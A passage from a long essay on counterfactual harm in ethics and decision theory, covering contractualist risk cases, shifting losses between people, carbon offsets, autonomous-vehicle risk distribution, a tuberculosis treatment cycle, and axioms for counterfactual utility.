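|---|---|---|---|
| **Ex ante, by what we know** (Johann Frick) | People we can identify, at their apparent risk | Endanger California | Endanger California |
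| **Ex ante, by real chances** (Steuwer) | Anyone whose identity is already settled, known or not | Bob loses his leg | Endanger California |
| **Ex post** (Otsuka's judgement of both cases) | Whoever ends up as the victim | Bob loses his leg | Bob loses his leg |

Steuwer argues against Frick that contractualism requires an act to be justifiable to each person, whether or not we can find them. A president could apologise to "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" and be speaking to exactly one person. Adding her name and birthday would give no further reason for or against the policy. Steuwer also describes a doctor with two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric. One has disease x and the other disease y, but the doctor doesn't know which is which and has to give both the same treatment. She knows that the treatment will help one at the other's expense, even though she could tell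 herself that both have the same prospects.

In Wheel, the president could not address the same apology to any particular person when making the decision. If the government took Bob's leg instead, nobody could tell him whose life this had saved, because the wheel would never spin. Steuwer therefore distinguishes doomed victims, who were certain to suffer once someone acted, from luckless ones, who had a good chance of escaping.

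Steuwer applies the distinction to vaccines. Victims are luckless if the vaccine occasionally kills through a random mutation, and doomed if it kills people with a certain genetic predisposition. The doomed have a stronger complaint, even though the death rate is the same. Steuwer's view is the closest match in ethics to Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy, which also averages over chance but not over differences between people.

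A story from the Second World War gives some support to the idea that people object to dooming others. The mathematician Anatol Rapoport, who couldn't vouch for its truth, described an air base where pilots had a one in four chance of surviving their missions. If half the pilots had flown one-way missions with more bombs and less fuel, the other half could have stayed home, and the survival rate would have doubled. The base rejected the plan. Steuwer thinks the plan would be just as objectionable if nobody knew which planes were on one-way missions.

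Many people share that reaction, but there are other explanations for it. Nir Eyal suggests that people react this way because the commanders would be killing the pilots themselves, whereas otherwise the enemy would kill them. Steuwer replies that his reaction would be the same if saboteurs had removed the fuel and the commanders could still call the planes back.

If the laws of physics determine every spin in advance, there might be no luckless victims. Steuwer answers that chance can still exist at the level of human action. Someone can choose to flip a coin, but can't choose to flip it with a force between 0.18345 and 0.18348 newtons. A lottery won by whoever has the earliest birthday is different, because the birthdays already determine the winner, even if nobody knows them. By that standard, people whose Social Security numbers are divisible by 7 are doomed, and Steuwer wouldn't average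 over them as Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest.

### Adding up single patients

Frick defends mass vaccination by starting with one person, who can rationally accept a vaccine against an unpleasant but non-fatal disease even if it carries a tiny risk of a lethal allergic reaction. If vaccinating that person is right, vaccinating a second in the same position seems right too, and so on through the whole population. An ex post contractualist has to object at some point, because in a large enough population somebody is almost certain to die.

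Steuwer thinks the best reply is that the imagined consent comes from ignorance. Someone in the population has the allergy, and a guardian who knew all the facts would refuse the vaccine for that person. Steuwer accepts this reply for allergies but not for cases where chance alone decides who dies, because even a person who knew every fact about themselves would still take the gamble.

Similarly, each snakebite patient would choose the new antidote if they knew nothing about their genes. With full information, five in 42 would object to the switch, six would demand it, and the other 31 would have nothing at stake. The choice therefore looks unanimous because the patients don't know their genes, but their disagreement under full information doesn't show that the hospital should keep the current antidote.

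In cases of pure chance, Steuwer's own view has implications that are hard to accept. Suppose the wheel kills ten Californians instead of one. Each resident's risk is still only 1 in 4 million, so he thinks it can be permissible to save Bob's leg and let the wheel spin. He also thinks a government could permissibly use a vaccine with the same risk of death to spare all Californians a two-month limp, and that each Californian would have to accept such a risk to call an ambulance for Bob.

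Ex post contractualists would want to avoid that result, and Steuwer thinks they should accept a principle of equal treatment for equal statistical loss. Under this principle, we treat two cases alike if they have the same expected loss and differ only in how the possible losses are spread across outcomes. Wheel, Guns and Gas would then be equally hard to justify. But in Gas, even the worst-off Californian has only a 1 in 40 million chance of dying. Ex post contractualists could make this risk outweigh Bob's leg only by adding up 40 million tiny complaints, which they refuse to do for the football fans.

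In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska (2025) rejects the principle for a different reason. Suppose you must either fire a revolver once at a person in front of you or destroy a closed box. The revolver has one bullet in six chambers, and someone has already spun the cylinder. There is a one in six chance that the box contains a person. The expected loss is the same, but Zameska argues that contractualists must destroy the box, because the person facing the revolver certainly exists and is owed a justification, while the box may contain nobody to owe one to.

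By the same reasoning, you would have to destroy the box even if it had a one in six chance of holding a hundred people. Zameska accepts that this is implausible and says readers may take it as an argument against contractualism. Utilitarians and anyone else who counts expected deaths will probably do so.

### Settled fates and known names

Zameska's revolver also raises a problem for the idea that harm matters because a person's fate is already settled. After the spin but before the shot, the bullet's position is fixed, so whether we call the risk chance or ignorance depends on which moment we pick. Gelman and Mikhaeil avoid this by counting the spin as part of the treatment. Suppose instead that someone spins both the six-chamber and the seven-chamber gun before the player chooses between them. His response type is then as fixed as a snakebite patient's. It would still be absurd for him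 to refuse the safer seven-chamber gun, even though there is a 5/42 chance that switching to it will kill him when he would otherwise have lived.

A determinate victim isn't enough to justify the unequal weights. The player with the two guns is one person trying to survive, and no one else loses if he improves his odds. In the snakebite case, some people gain from the switch because others lose. Determinate victims matter there because without them we couldn't divide the patients into winners and losers.

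Knowing the victims' names doesn't seem necessary either. The snakebite switch seems to harm people before anyone has tested their genes, and Steuwer's president owes the unknown Californian as much as a known one. Names do have practical value, because a hospital that could test patients and stock both antidotes would save 41 in every 42. If it could stock only one, testing would identify five in every 42 who would die because of the switch, and many doctors would then find it harder to go ahead. But testing would also identify six who would die because the hospital kept the current antidote, and their complaint is just as strong.

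The ethics of determinate victims therefore explains why we speak of harm in the snakebite case, but it doesn't justify counting the five deaths double. Steuwer allows contractualists to add up complaints of similar strength, and six outweigh five. Anonymous Pareto, a principle Voorhoeve finds attractive in *Should Losses Count?*, also supports the switch. It ranks one distribution above another if we could reassign who gets which outcome in the first so that nobody is worse off than in the second and somebody is better off. The new antidote meets this condition because 36 of 42 people survive with it, compared with 35 with the current one. The philosopher Frances Kamm objects that the principle ignores what each particular person stands to lose, but here the losses on each side are the same.

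Voorhoeve sets aside any special claim that people might have to the status quo, but such a claim may be why the snakebite switch is uncomfortable. If a new hospital had neither antidote and was deciding which to buy, hardly anyone would object to the one that works for more people. The response types would be the same, but the hospital would not be taking a treatment away from the five patients.

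## Moving losses from some people to others

Suppose Ann and Bob start out equally well off. Ann will lose 1 unit of well-being if a policy stays as it is, and Bob will lose 1 unit if it changes. One of them loses 1 unit either way, so the outcome distribution is the same. But if keeping the existing policy is the baseline action, changing it does a counterfactual harm of 1 to Bob and brings a benefit of 1 to Ann. Summed over people, the change scores −λ under the harm-penalised rule and the existing policy scores 0, so a decision maker with any positive harm aversion leaves the loss with Ann. If Bob had been the one losing under the existing policy, the same decision maker would have left the loss with him.

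Someone who follows the rule may keep the policy already in place even when an alternative would kill far fewer people. If a change would kill k people and save m others, they would make it only if m > (1 + λ)k. Undoing the change would kill the m people and save the k, so they would undo it only if k > (1 + λ)m. When m lies between k/(1 + λ) and (1 + λ)k, they would keep whichever policy they started with. At λ = 1, a country whose policy kills 190 people would keep it even though an alternative would kill only 100 others. A neighbouring country that started with the alternative would keep that, and would have 90 fewer deaths.

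Measuring harm against a default utility leaves the problem in place, because someone still has to set the default. Beckers and colleagues accept that people will disagree about it and regard this as a feature of their definition. In one of their examples, a hospital uses software to look for tumours in brain scans. The software is more accurate overall than the human alternative but misses some operable tumours, and a patient dies after it misses one. The family compares the software's result with what a human would probably have found. The hospital says that its policy is the best available and that only outcomes possible under the policy should count. The family is in Bob's position. Ann's counterpart is a patient, probably unaware of it, who is alive because the software caught a tumour that a human would have missed.

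### Anonymity

Welfare economists often start from the opposite principle, called anonymity. Under this principle, changing who has which level of well-being makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Adding up everyone's well-being satisfies anonymity, and so does judging a society by its worst-off member. Under either method, moving the loss from Ann to Bob changes nothing. Someone who didn't know whether they would be Ann or Bob would have no reason to care about the move either.

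Ann and Bob's equal starting point matters here because anonymity applies to how people end up, not to their losses. If Ann instead started with 10 and Bob with 5, a loss of 1 for Ann would leave them with 9 and 5, while the same loss for Bob would leave them with 10 and 4. These outcomes are not reorderings of each other, so an egalitarian can accept anonymity and still object to moving the loss to Bob.

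The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that principles like these ignore the history of a distribution. If Ann has 5 and Bob has 10, and Ann robs Bob of 5, they have changed places, and anonymity gives no reason to object. Varian's *Distributive Justice, Welfare Economics, and the Theory of Fairness* defends welfare economics against Nozick. An economist could object to the robbery because it also makes people afraid and leads them to spend money on locks, which lowers the total. But most people would say that Ann wronged Bob even if nobody else ever heard about it.

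So anonymity is a plausible way to compare two states of the world, but a much less plausible complete account of what people may do to each other. A harm penalty is one attempt to complete that account. Whether it is the right addition depends on why people are reluctant to move a loss to someone else.

### Why moving a loss can seem wrong

In *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms*, Elson (2024) describes a case very close to Ann and Bob's. A lecturer learns that the air-conditioning unit above Willemena's seat will explode and injure whoever sits there. He can't warn her, because saboteurs would then injure the whole class. He could get William to swap seats with her without explaining why. One student would be hurt either way, but Elson thinks the lecturer would do William an injustice by moving him.

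Several explanations fit. The lecturer would be injuring William, whereas otherwise he would only have let Willemena get hurt. William was safe, and perhaps he had a claim to stay safe. The lecturer also picked him out as the victim. Finally, William and Willemena are separate people, so her escape does nothing to make up for his injury. Other cases pull these explanations apart:

| Case | Does someone's act move the loss? | Was the new victim safe before? | Does anyone know who the new victim will be? | Does it seem wrong? |
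|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The lecturer moves William under the unit** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **He shuffles the whole class, not knowing which unit will explode** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **The wind blows poison gas from Ann's village to Bob's** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **An engineer fills in a channel that Bob secretly dug to send polluted water past Ann's farm** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Elson gives the first two cases and the verdicts on them. The other two cases are new here, and their verdicts are the ones most people would probably give.

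In every row, the new victim had been safe, so having been safe isn't enough for a complaint. If Bob were entitled to the weather he was going to get, officials would have had a reason to put up a screen to keep the gas over Ann's village, if they could have done so at no cost. They had no such reason. The shuffled class suggests that causing someone's injury isn't enough either. Elson sharpens the point by imagining that the students are playing musical chairs. Who gets hurt depends on whether the lecturer stops the music now or in 30 seconds, and it's hard to say which choice would count as leaving things alone.

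In the polluted water case, the baseline was unjust. If the baseline is the present flow, filling in the channel harms Bob, so a harm-averse engineer would leave the pollution with Ann. Richens and colleagues could avoid this by using the flow before Bob dug as the baseline. But the reason for choosing that baseline is that Bob had no right to dig, and once we know that, we can see what the engineer should do without calculating H.

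Being better off than others doesn't necessarily cancel a person's complaint. *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged* (2016) describes Jennifer, who raises the cancer risk in a wealthy neighbourhood by driving near people's homes for no good reason. The residents have legitimate grounds to object despite their wealth. Jennifer could spend $1,000 to remove as much gas from the area as her driving released, which would return their risk to its earlier level. If she cleaned up a poorer neighbourhood instead, the wealthy residents would still bear the extra risk, and we would have to decide whether their advantages make that acceptable.

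### Killing and letting die

Many philosophers would explain William's complaint by the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, which says that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons against letting them suffer similar harm. According to *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the doctrine explains why it seems wrong to take one person's organs to save three others but permissible to let one person drown to save three others.

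Counterfactual harm gives the same answer if the baseline is that nobody gets rescued. H is then 1 for taking the organs and 0 for rescuing the three swimmers. But suppose a lifeboat is already heading for the one swimmer when the crew notice the other three. If they turn round, the one swimmer loses a rescue that was already on its way, so H is 1 and B is 3, as with the organs. Any λ above 2 then rules out turning, even though the crew wouldn't be killing anyone. H measures how far people fall below the baseline, which often, but not always, involves killing.

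The mismatch also appears when people divert an existing danger. In the trolley case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. Many people would turn it, but far fewer would let a surgeon kill a healthy passer-by to give his organs to five patients. Both acts have B = 5 and H = 1. The harm-penalised rule allows both if λ is below 4 and forbids both if λ is above 4, so no value of λ fits the common view. The distinction between killing and letting die doesn't separate the cases either, because the bystander and the surgeon both kill. Philosophers usually look for the difference in how the death comes about. The bystander redirects an existing danger, while the surgeon creates a new one and needs the victim's body to save the five.

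In the organ case, Beckers and colleagues take the default to be that the patients and Billy, a passer-by, continue in their current state of health. Killing Billy then harms him, and they say that sparing him harms no one. That is true only if the patients' default includes dying of their illnesses, because otherwise all five would end up below it. This fits poorly with the default of being cured, which they chose for the two treatments with the same recovery rate. They could reply that sick people have a claim to a drug but not to Billy's organs. Most people would probably agree, but the default then depends on a judgement about what people may claim from each other.

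### Victims nobody can identify

Elson uses the classroom to defend carbon offsets, which are payments to reduce or remove emissions somewhere else. His return flight from London to Montreal emitted about 2.09 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a website offered to offset it for £14.61. Because the weather is chaotic, the flight and the offset will almost certainly affect different people. Elson imagines the results in more detail than anyone could know them:

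| Choice | Jessica (2027) | Sumaiya (2057) | Alex (2087) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stay at home** | safe | tornado | safe |
| **Fly** | tornado | safe | tornado |
| **Fly and offset** | tornado | safe | safe |

Compared with staying at home, flying with an offset has H = 1 and B = 1. This is the same swap as the one between Ann and Bob, with Sumaiya as Ann and Jessica as Bob. The philosopher Orri Stefánsson argues that offsetting is unjust because helping one person doesn't repair the harm to another.

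Barry and Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, reply that it is easy to confuse causing somebody to suffer who would otherwise have escaped with worsening somebody's chances. Suppose a lottery will pick one of 100 people to suffer, and you shake the bag just before the draw. There is a 99 percent chance that you change who the victim is, but everyone's risk is still 1 in 100. They think only worsening someone's chances makes an act reckless or negligent.

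They illustrate the difference with two boaters. Meg's motor boat puts toxin into a river, and she runs an extractor that removes the same amount. Greg's boat pollutes the same river, but he runs his extractor in a different one. Both leave the total amount of toxin unchanged, and both may change who falls ill. Only Greg raises the risk for an identifiable group, the people downstream on the first river. An interventional measure applied to each river separately would show this, whereas H could be the same for both boaters.

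Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms*, doubts that not knowing who is harmed makes things better. If nobody can find Jessica, nobody can compensate her, which he thinks is a further injustice. He also thinks the natural default is not to intervene, just as someone who can't decide whether to buy a lottery ticket should keep their money. The point about compensation counts somewhat against flying for pleasure, but less against shuffling the class, because the lecturer will see whom the explosion injures and can try to compensate them.

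Offsets also tend to work more like Greg's extractor than their defenders would like. A plane emits carbon at once but trees absorb it slowly, so offsetting a flight with trees moves risk towards people who live sooner. Barry and Cullity start from John Broome's estimate that a lifetime of emissions shortens other people's lives by about six months in total, and assume that the carbon stays in the air for 1,000 years. If offsets take effect a year late on average, a thousandth of the harm remains, or about four hours of life. Mintz-Woo notes that trees take decades. By the same arithmetic, a 20-year lag leaves almost 90 hours. For comparison, Barry and Cullity calculate that one American's 50 years of driving takes about 80 hours of life from pedestrians under 20.

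### If every action moves losses around

Flying is one of many actions that change who gets hurt. Barry and Cullity point out that pressing the button at a pedestrian crossing changes the timing of many drivers' journeys, and so probably changes who has accidents later. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue in *The Paralysis Argument* that, because of such effects, ordinary constraints on doing harm imply that we should try to do as little as possible. The central steps, quoted in the blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), are that we have no more reason to expect benefits than harms among an action's indirect effects, and that harms weigh more, so we should avoid having significant indirect effects.

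The harm-penalised rule leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that pressing the button will change who the victims of 100 future road accidents are, but not how many there are. Then H and B are both 100, and pressing it scores −100λ, which no saving of time could outweigh. One response is to average over chance before comparing, as Gelman and Mikhaeil do with the revolvers. Pressing the button then harms no one if it leaves everyone's chances unchanged. Elson instead denies that there's a baseline, because not pressing the button also changes who has accidents. Even dying on the spot would affect the traffic, since an ambulance would have to drive through it. MacAskill and Mogensen think the most promising response is to accept, in practice, a very demanding duty to benefit people in the long run.

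Mintz-Woo offers a compromise based on the separateness of persons. A strong version forbids any act that harms one person, whatever others gain, which amounts to an infinite λ and does lead to paralysis. His moderate version lets us shift harms if doing so reduces the expected total, but not if the total stays the same. This is close to setting λ just above zero. The loss would stay with Ann if moving it left the total unchanged, but we could move it if that reduced the total by more than a trivial amount. Mintz-Woo describes the concern about shifting harms as perhaps more of a tie-breaker than a decisive consideration.

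### Losses that fall on one group

With larger numbers, people also care about how losses cluster. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each cause 1 unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. Under one policy, the victims are effectively random. Under the other, they all come from an identifiable group, such as poor African-Americans. If the group has 10,000 members, say, and nobody would suffer under the baseline, the figures look like this:

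| Policy | Harmed in the group | Harmed among everyone else | Total harm H |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Victims effectively random** | about 100 of 10,000 (1%) | about 900 of 90,000 (1%) | 1,000 |
| **Victims all from the group** | 1,000 of 10,000 (10%) | 0 of 90,000 (0%) | 1,000 |

Summed counterfactual harm is the same for both policies. The outcome distribution in each group shows the difference, without requiring knowledge of what would have happened to any particular person. One could also calculate counterfactual harm separately for each group, but that usually requires assumptions that comparing group rates doesn't.

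A harm penalty can even favor keeping the unfair policy. Suppose the policy that harms only the group is already in force, and a reformer proposes spreading the burden at random. About 10 of the 1,000 current victims would be harmed again, 990 would be spared, and 990 new people would be harmed. With the existing policy as the baseline, the reform scores −990λ, so a harm-averse government would reject it at every positive λ.

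Beckers and colleagues sketch a remedy that adds up the harms to individuals, then adds a fixed penalty, α, if the average harm in any protected group exceeds the population average by more than β. Under the policy that harms only the group, these averages are 0.10 and 0.01, so with β set at 0.05 it gets the penalty, while the random policy doesn't. The groups must be listed in advance, but they needn't be the usual ones. A group could be an integrated middle-class neighbourhood that suffers most of the damage from a new freeway, and Beckers and colleagues suggest that even a single person could count as one.

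The penalty is a crude sketch, since it's the same whether a group's excess harm is slightly above β or far above it. The paper also notes that with a large enough α, a policy that harms no listed group disproportionately will always beat one that does. But then a policy that harmed 50,000 people evenly would beat one that harmed 1,000 people in a single group, and few people would accept that. A penalty that grew with the excess would avoid the worst of this, though somebody would still have to decide how fast it should grow.

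### Safer cars with different victims

Road safety policy has the same structure, because a vehicle that protects the people inside it can endanger those outside. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, cite the German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Vehicles, under which licensing automated systems is justifiable only if they promise less harm than human driving. That condition sets a baseline but leaves open who may bear the remaining harm. Here are invented figures for two designs that both meet it if we count total deaths:

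| Deaths per year | Human driving | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Car occupants** | 60 | 30 | 54 |
| **Pedestrians** | 40 | 60 | 36 |
| **Total** | 100 | 90 | 90 |

Design A raises pedestrian deaths by half, while Design B makes both groups safer, yet H is nearly the same for both. Fatal crashes are rare and depend on tiny differences in timing. If we therefore treat each person's fate under the two kinds of driving as independent, almost none of the 90 people who die under each design would have died with human drivers. H is then close to 90 and B close to 100 for both designs, and any λ above about 0.11 rules out even Design B, which lowers the risk for everyone. The separate death rates show much more clearly why pedestrians could object to Design A.

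*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) discusses how engineers make such choices in practice. Most risk management satisfies anonymity, because it assigns every life the same value regardless of who is at risk. The US Department of Transportation put this value of a statistical life at $9.4 million. The paper argues that this approach seems fair but ignores that some people bear a risk without sharing equally in its benefits. It describes a patent in which a car has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. Moving away from the truck would protect the car's passengers but bring it closer to the small car, whose occupants gain nothing.

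*Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) suggests that each party's fair share of risk is plausibly quite different when a conflict involves pedestrians or cyclists.

Simulations provide some evidence that programming can move risk in this way. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) compared three algorithms for planning a car's path on urban, rural and highway roads. One minimised only the car's own risk, one ignored risk, and one tried to distribute risk fairly. Among the 100 highest risks recorded for each group of road users, third parties, especially vulnerable ones such as pedestrians, faced significantly lower risks with the fair algorithm. The simulated accidents broadly matched this pattern, but there were few of them. Comparing the highest risks doesn't show whether total deaths would stay the same, so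 the simulations only partly match the case of Ann and Bob.

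## Three treatments that each look less harmful than the last

Ann and Bob's policy changed only once, but medical treatments tend to change repeatedly. Researchers test a new drug against the current one, and if doctors adopt the new drug, the next one is tested against it. In *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) describe how a hospital could choose the less harmful treatment at every stage and still end up with one that leaves most patients worse off than no treatment would.

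### Six outcomes and two trials

The hypothetical patients have latent tuberculosis, an infection that hasn't yet become active disease. Sawant and Stensrud rank six possible outcomes and use each outcome's rank as its score. The last three columns show what happens to every six patients.

| Score | Outcome | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Death within a year | 1 | 0 | 0 |
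| 2 | Tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | Tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Latent tuberculosis | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Cure with some side effects | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | Cure without side effects | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | **Average score** | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Strong antibiotics prevent every death, but they cause nausea, so half the patients don't take them properly and develop a highly resistant infection. Weak antibiotics cause no nausea but cure only one patient in six.

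The averages are equal, so an interventional measure on this scale finds no harm in any switch. Sawant and Stensrud compare it with a rule that counts people. The rule says to switch to a new treatment if at least as many patients do better on it as do worse. The trials don't show how the outcomes pair up within each patient, but they do set limits:

- **From no treatment to strong antibiotics.** The half whom strong antibiotics cure all do better, since untreated they would have died or stayed infected. For the other half, a resistant infection is an improvement only if they would otherwise have died, which is true of at most one patient in six. So between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients do better, and the rest do worse.
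- **From strong to weak antibiotics.** The half who get a highly resistant infection on strong antibiotics all do better, because even the worse outcome on weak antibiotics is less serious. The half whom strong antibiotics cure do better only if weak antibiotics cure them without side effects, which again happens to at most one patient in six. The limits are the same, 1/2 and 2/3.
- **From no treatment to weak antibiotics.** The only patients who do better are the one in six who would have died and the one in six whom weak antibiotics cure. If these are the same people, 5/6 of patients do worse. If they are different people, 2/3 do worse.

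Under the rule, both of the hospital's switches are therefore acceptable, but no treatment is better than weak antibiotics. This violates transitivity, the requirement that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. A hospital that kept applying the rule would stop treating its patients and could then repeat the same switches.

Knowing every patient's response type wouldn't help. Sawant and Stensrud give a joint distribution in which healthier patients tend to do better on every treatment, as one might expect in practice. (The table corrects a misprint in one of their four groups, which would otherwise contradict the trial results.)

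| Patients in every six | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Four of these six patients do better after switching to strong antibiotics, four after switching from strong to weak antibiotics, and four after returning to no treatment. A strict cycle, in which each change helps more patients than it harms, is avoided only if the patients who would do worst on one treatment do best on the next. In that case, as many patients do better as do worse after each of the first two switches, but two thirds still do worse on weak antibiotics than untreated.

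### Three people who take turns

The three treatments have different outcome distributions, and only no treatment lets anyone die within the year. Someone could therefore choose between them without any idea of counterfactual harm. In a variant that isn't in the papers, the distributions are identical. Three people each end up at level 1, 2 or 3 of well-being, with 3 the best, and a government chooses between three plans:

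| | Ann | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan X** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Plan Y** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Plan Z** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Moving from X to Y helps Ann and Bob and hurts Carol. Moving from Y to Z helps Ann and Carol and hurts Bob, and moving from Z back to X helps Bob and Carol and hurts Ann. If the three voted, each move would win two to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem with majority voting in the eighteenth century.

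A government that made all three moves would record six benefits and three harms, although everyone would be back where they started. Anonymity avoids this result because it implies that the plans are equally good, but a measure that satisfies anonymity can't show that Carol has lost anything under Y.

### What the cycle needs

The cycle depends on counting how many patients are helped or harmed and on changing the baseline action at every step. Sawant and Stensrud blame the counting, because it treats small and large changes alike. A switch to strong antibiotics that saves a patient's life counts as one benefit, and so does a switch to weak antibiotics that gives a patient the same cure without the side effects.

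The three-person version has the same flaw. Each move gives two people one unit each and takes two units from the third. If we add up the sizes of the gains and losses, B and H are both 2. Every move is therefore a tie when the harm aversion λ is zero, and the harm-penalised rule rejects every move when λ is positive.

More generally, a rule that weighs the sizes of harms and benefits can't produce a cycle, even if the baseline moves. With λ at zero or above, the rule that Richens and colleagues propose allows a switch only if benefit exceeds harm. Benefit minus harm is the gain in average utility, so every switch raises average utility, and a series of switches can never return to its starting point.

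Keeping one baseline also prevents a cycle, even for someone who ranks treatments by counting the people each one helps and hurts. With X as the baseline, Y helps one more person than it hurts and Z hurts one more than it helps, so the order from best to worst is Y, X, Z. The cycle returns only if the government adopts Y and makes it the new baseline, because Z helps more people than it hurts compared with Y.

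Richens and colleagues weighed the size of each harm and compared both of their treatments with no treatment. Their rule therefore doesn't produce a cycle in Sawant and Stensrud's case, even though Sawant and Stensrud call the usual notion of counterfactual harm "inadequate as a decision criterion in nonbinary settings". The case does count against choosing treatments to minimise the number of patients who do worse than on current care. That is a plausible way to choose, since trials often use current care as the control and many doctors would find a count of patients easier to explain than a utility scale.

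Giving harmed patients extra weight, λ, doesn't fix the head count. In the three-person version, the rule still approves every move if λ is below 1 and rejects every move if λ is above 1. In the tuberculosis case, the rule rejects both of the hospital's switches if λ is above 1, but if λ is between 0 and 1 it leaves both undecided, because the answer depends on where in its range the share of harmed patients lies. Sawant and Stensrud also doubt that one weight suits both trials, since a patient who gets a resistant infection instead of a cure loses much more than one who gets it instead of a latent infection.

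### The price of a fixed baseline

Weighing sizes against one fixed baseline gives every plan a single score, and single scores can't form a cycle. These are the harm-penalised scores in the three-person version, using total well-being as the utility:

| | Baseline X | Baseline Y | Baseline Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Score of X** | 6 | 6 − 2λ | 6 − 2λ |
| **Score of Y** | 6 − 2λ | 6 | 6 − 2λ |
| **Score of Z** | 6 − 2λ | 6 − 2λ | 6 |

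For any positive λ, the baseline plan ranks first and the other two tie. All three plans produce the same levels of well-being, so the ranking depends only on the choice of baseline. *The Concept of Harm in Medical Ethics* describes two alternatives to the counterfactual account of harm. On the temporal account, people are harmed if they are worse off than before, and on the non-comparative account, they are harmed if they are badly off. If one plan replaces another, the temporal account makes the replaced plan the new baseline. The non-comparative account has no baseline, and if only level 1 counts as badly off, one person is harmed under every plan.

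Weighing sizes also requires a scale, which a head count doesn't. Sawant and Stensrud show how much depends on it by trying two other sets of scores that keep the six outcomes in the same order:

| Scores from worst to best outcome | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

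The scores in the middle row put both kinds of cure far ahead of any infection, so strong antibiotics rank first. The scores in the bottom row put latent tuberculosis only slightly behind a cure, and the order reverses. Sawant and Stensrud say a suitable scale can produce any order of the three treatments. Their interventional measure is transitive, but only after someone has chosen the scale.

A harm-averse doctor has to choose both a scale and a baseline. On the middle row's scores, strong antibiotics give the four groups of patients above a benefit of 2.5 and a harm of about 0.67 per patient compared with no treatment, so a doctor who uses no treatment as the baseline prescribes them only if λ is below 2.75. A doctor with λ = 3 would treat nobody, and one patient in six would die. But if strong antibiotics were standard care and served as the baseline, the same doctor would keep prescribing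 them.

### Can such preferences be consistent?

In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki reply that these preferences are consistent if we describe their objects fully. They rely on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about choices between gambles. It has four axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, a person prefers one or is indifferent.
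- **Transitivity:** the person's preferences fit together in the way explained above.
- **Independence:** someone who prefers one gamble to another still does so after mixing each with the same third gamble in the same proportion.
- **Continuity:** a small enough change in the probabilities doesn't reverse a strict preference.

According to the theorem, a person's preferences obey all four axioms exactly when we can give every outcome a number such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value.

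The theorem leaves open what counts as an outcome. Usually it would be something like "the patient recovers", but Koch and colleagues define it as the treatment given, together with the patient's whole set of potential outcomes and any recorded characteristics of the patient. One such outcome is "the patient got strong antibiotics and recovered, and would have stayed infected without them". A counterfactual utility gives each of these longer descriptions a number, so the theorem applies to them as it does to any other outcomes. Koch and colleagues call the result an immediate application of the theorem.

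On this view, "strong antibiotics when the alternative was no treatment" and "strong antibiotics when the alternative was weak ones" are different options. The three-person cycle then becomes a ranking of six options. Choosing Y over X, Z over Y or X over Z is better for two of the three people, so these choices tie at the top. The three opposite choices tie at the bottom, which leaves no cycle in the ranking.

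The proof is correct, and it shows that people can care about counterfactual outcomes without contradicting themselves. But it makes transitivity very easy to satisfy here, because choices from different pairs never involve the same item. The government would still move from X to Y to Z and back to X, even though its preferences would be consistent at every step.

Koch and colleagues show more clearly what the two sides disagree on by adding a fifth axiom. Under this axiom, two situations are equally good if they involve the same treatment, the same kind of patient and the same distribution of actual outcomes, regardless of the counterfactual outcomes. Anyone who accepts all five axioms must use an ordinary utility function. Sawant and Stensrud's interventional measure satisfies the fifth axiom, but most of Ritov and Baron's students in effect rejected it when they tolerated more deaths from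 a vaccine that killed only children who would have died anyway.

There is also evidence that people care about what they would otherwise have received. Koch and colleagues cite an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000. Most also preferred a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. The second choice is the first with both chances of winning divided by four, so no fixed values for the two prizes can explain both preferences. A utility function that includes regret can explain them, if we treat the gambles as independent. This supports counterfactual utilities as a description of how people behave, but it doesn't show that doctors ought to use them, and regret over one's own money may have little to do with harm to a patient. But Mikhaeil concedes in *The Application Matters* that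 intuitions about Russian roulette can't refute such utilities in general.

### Ranking the treatments themselves

A doctor has to prescribe one treatment, so she needs a ranking of treatments. Koch and colleagues distinguish two ways to derive a ranking from a counterfactual utility.

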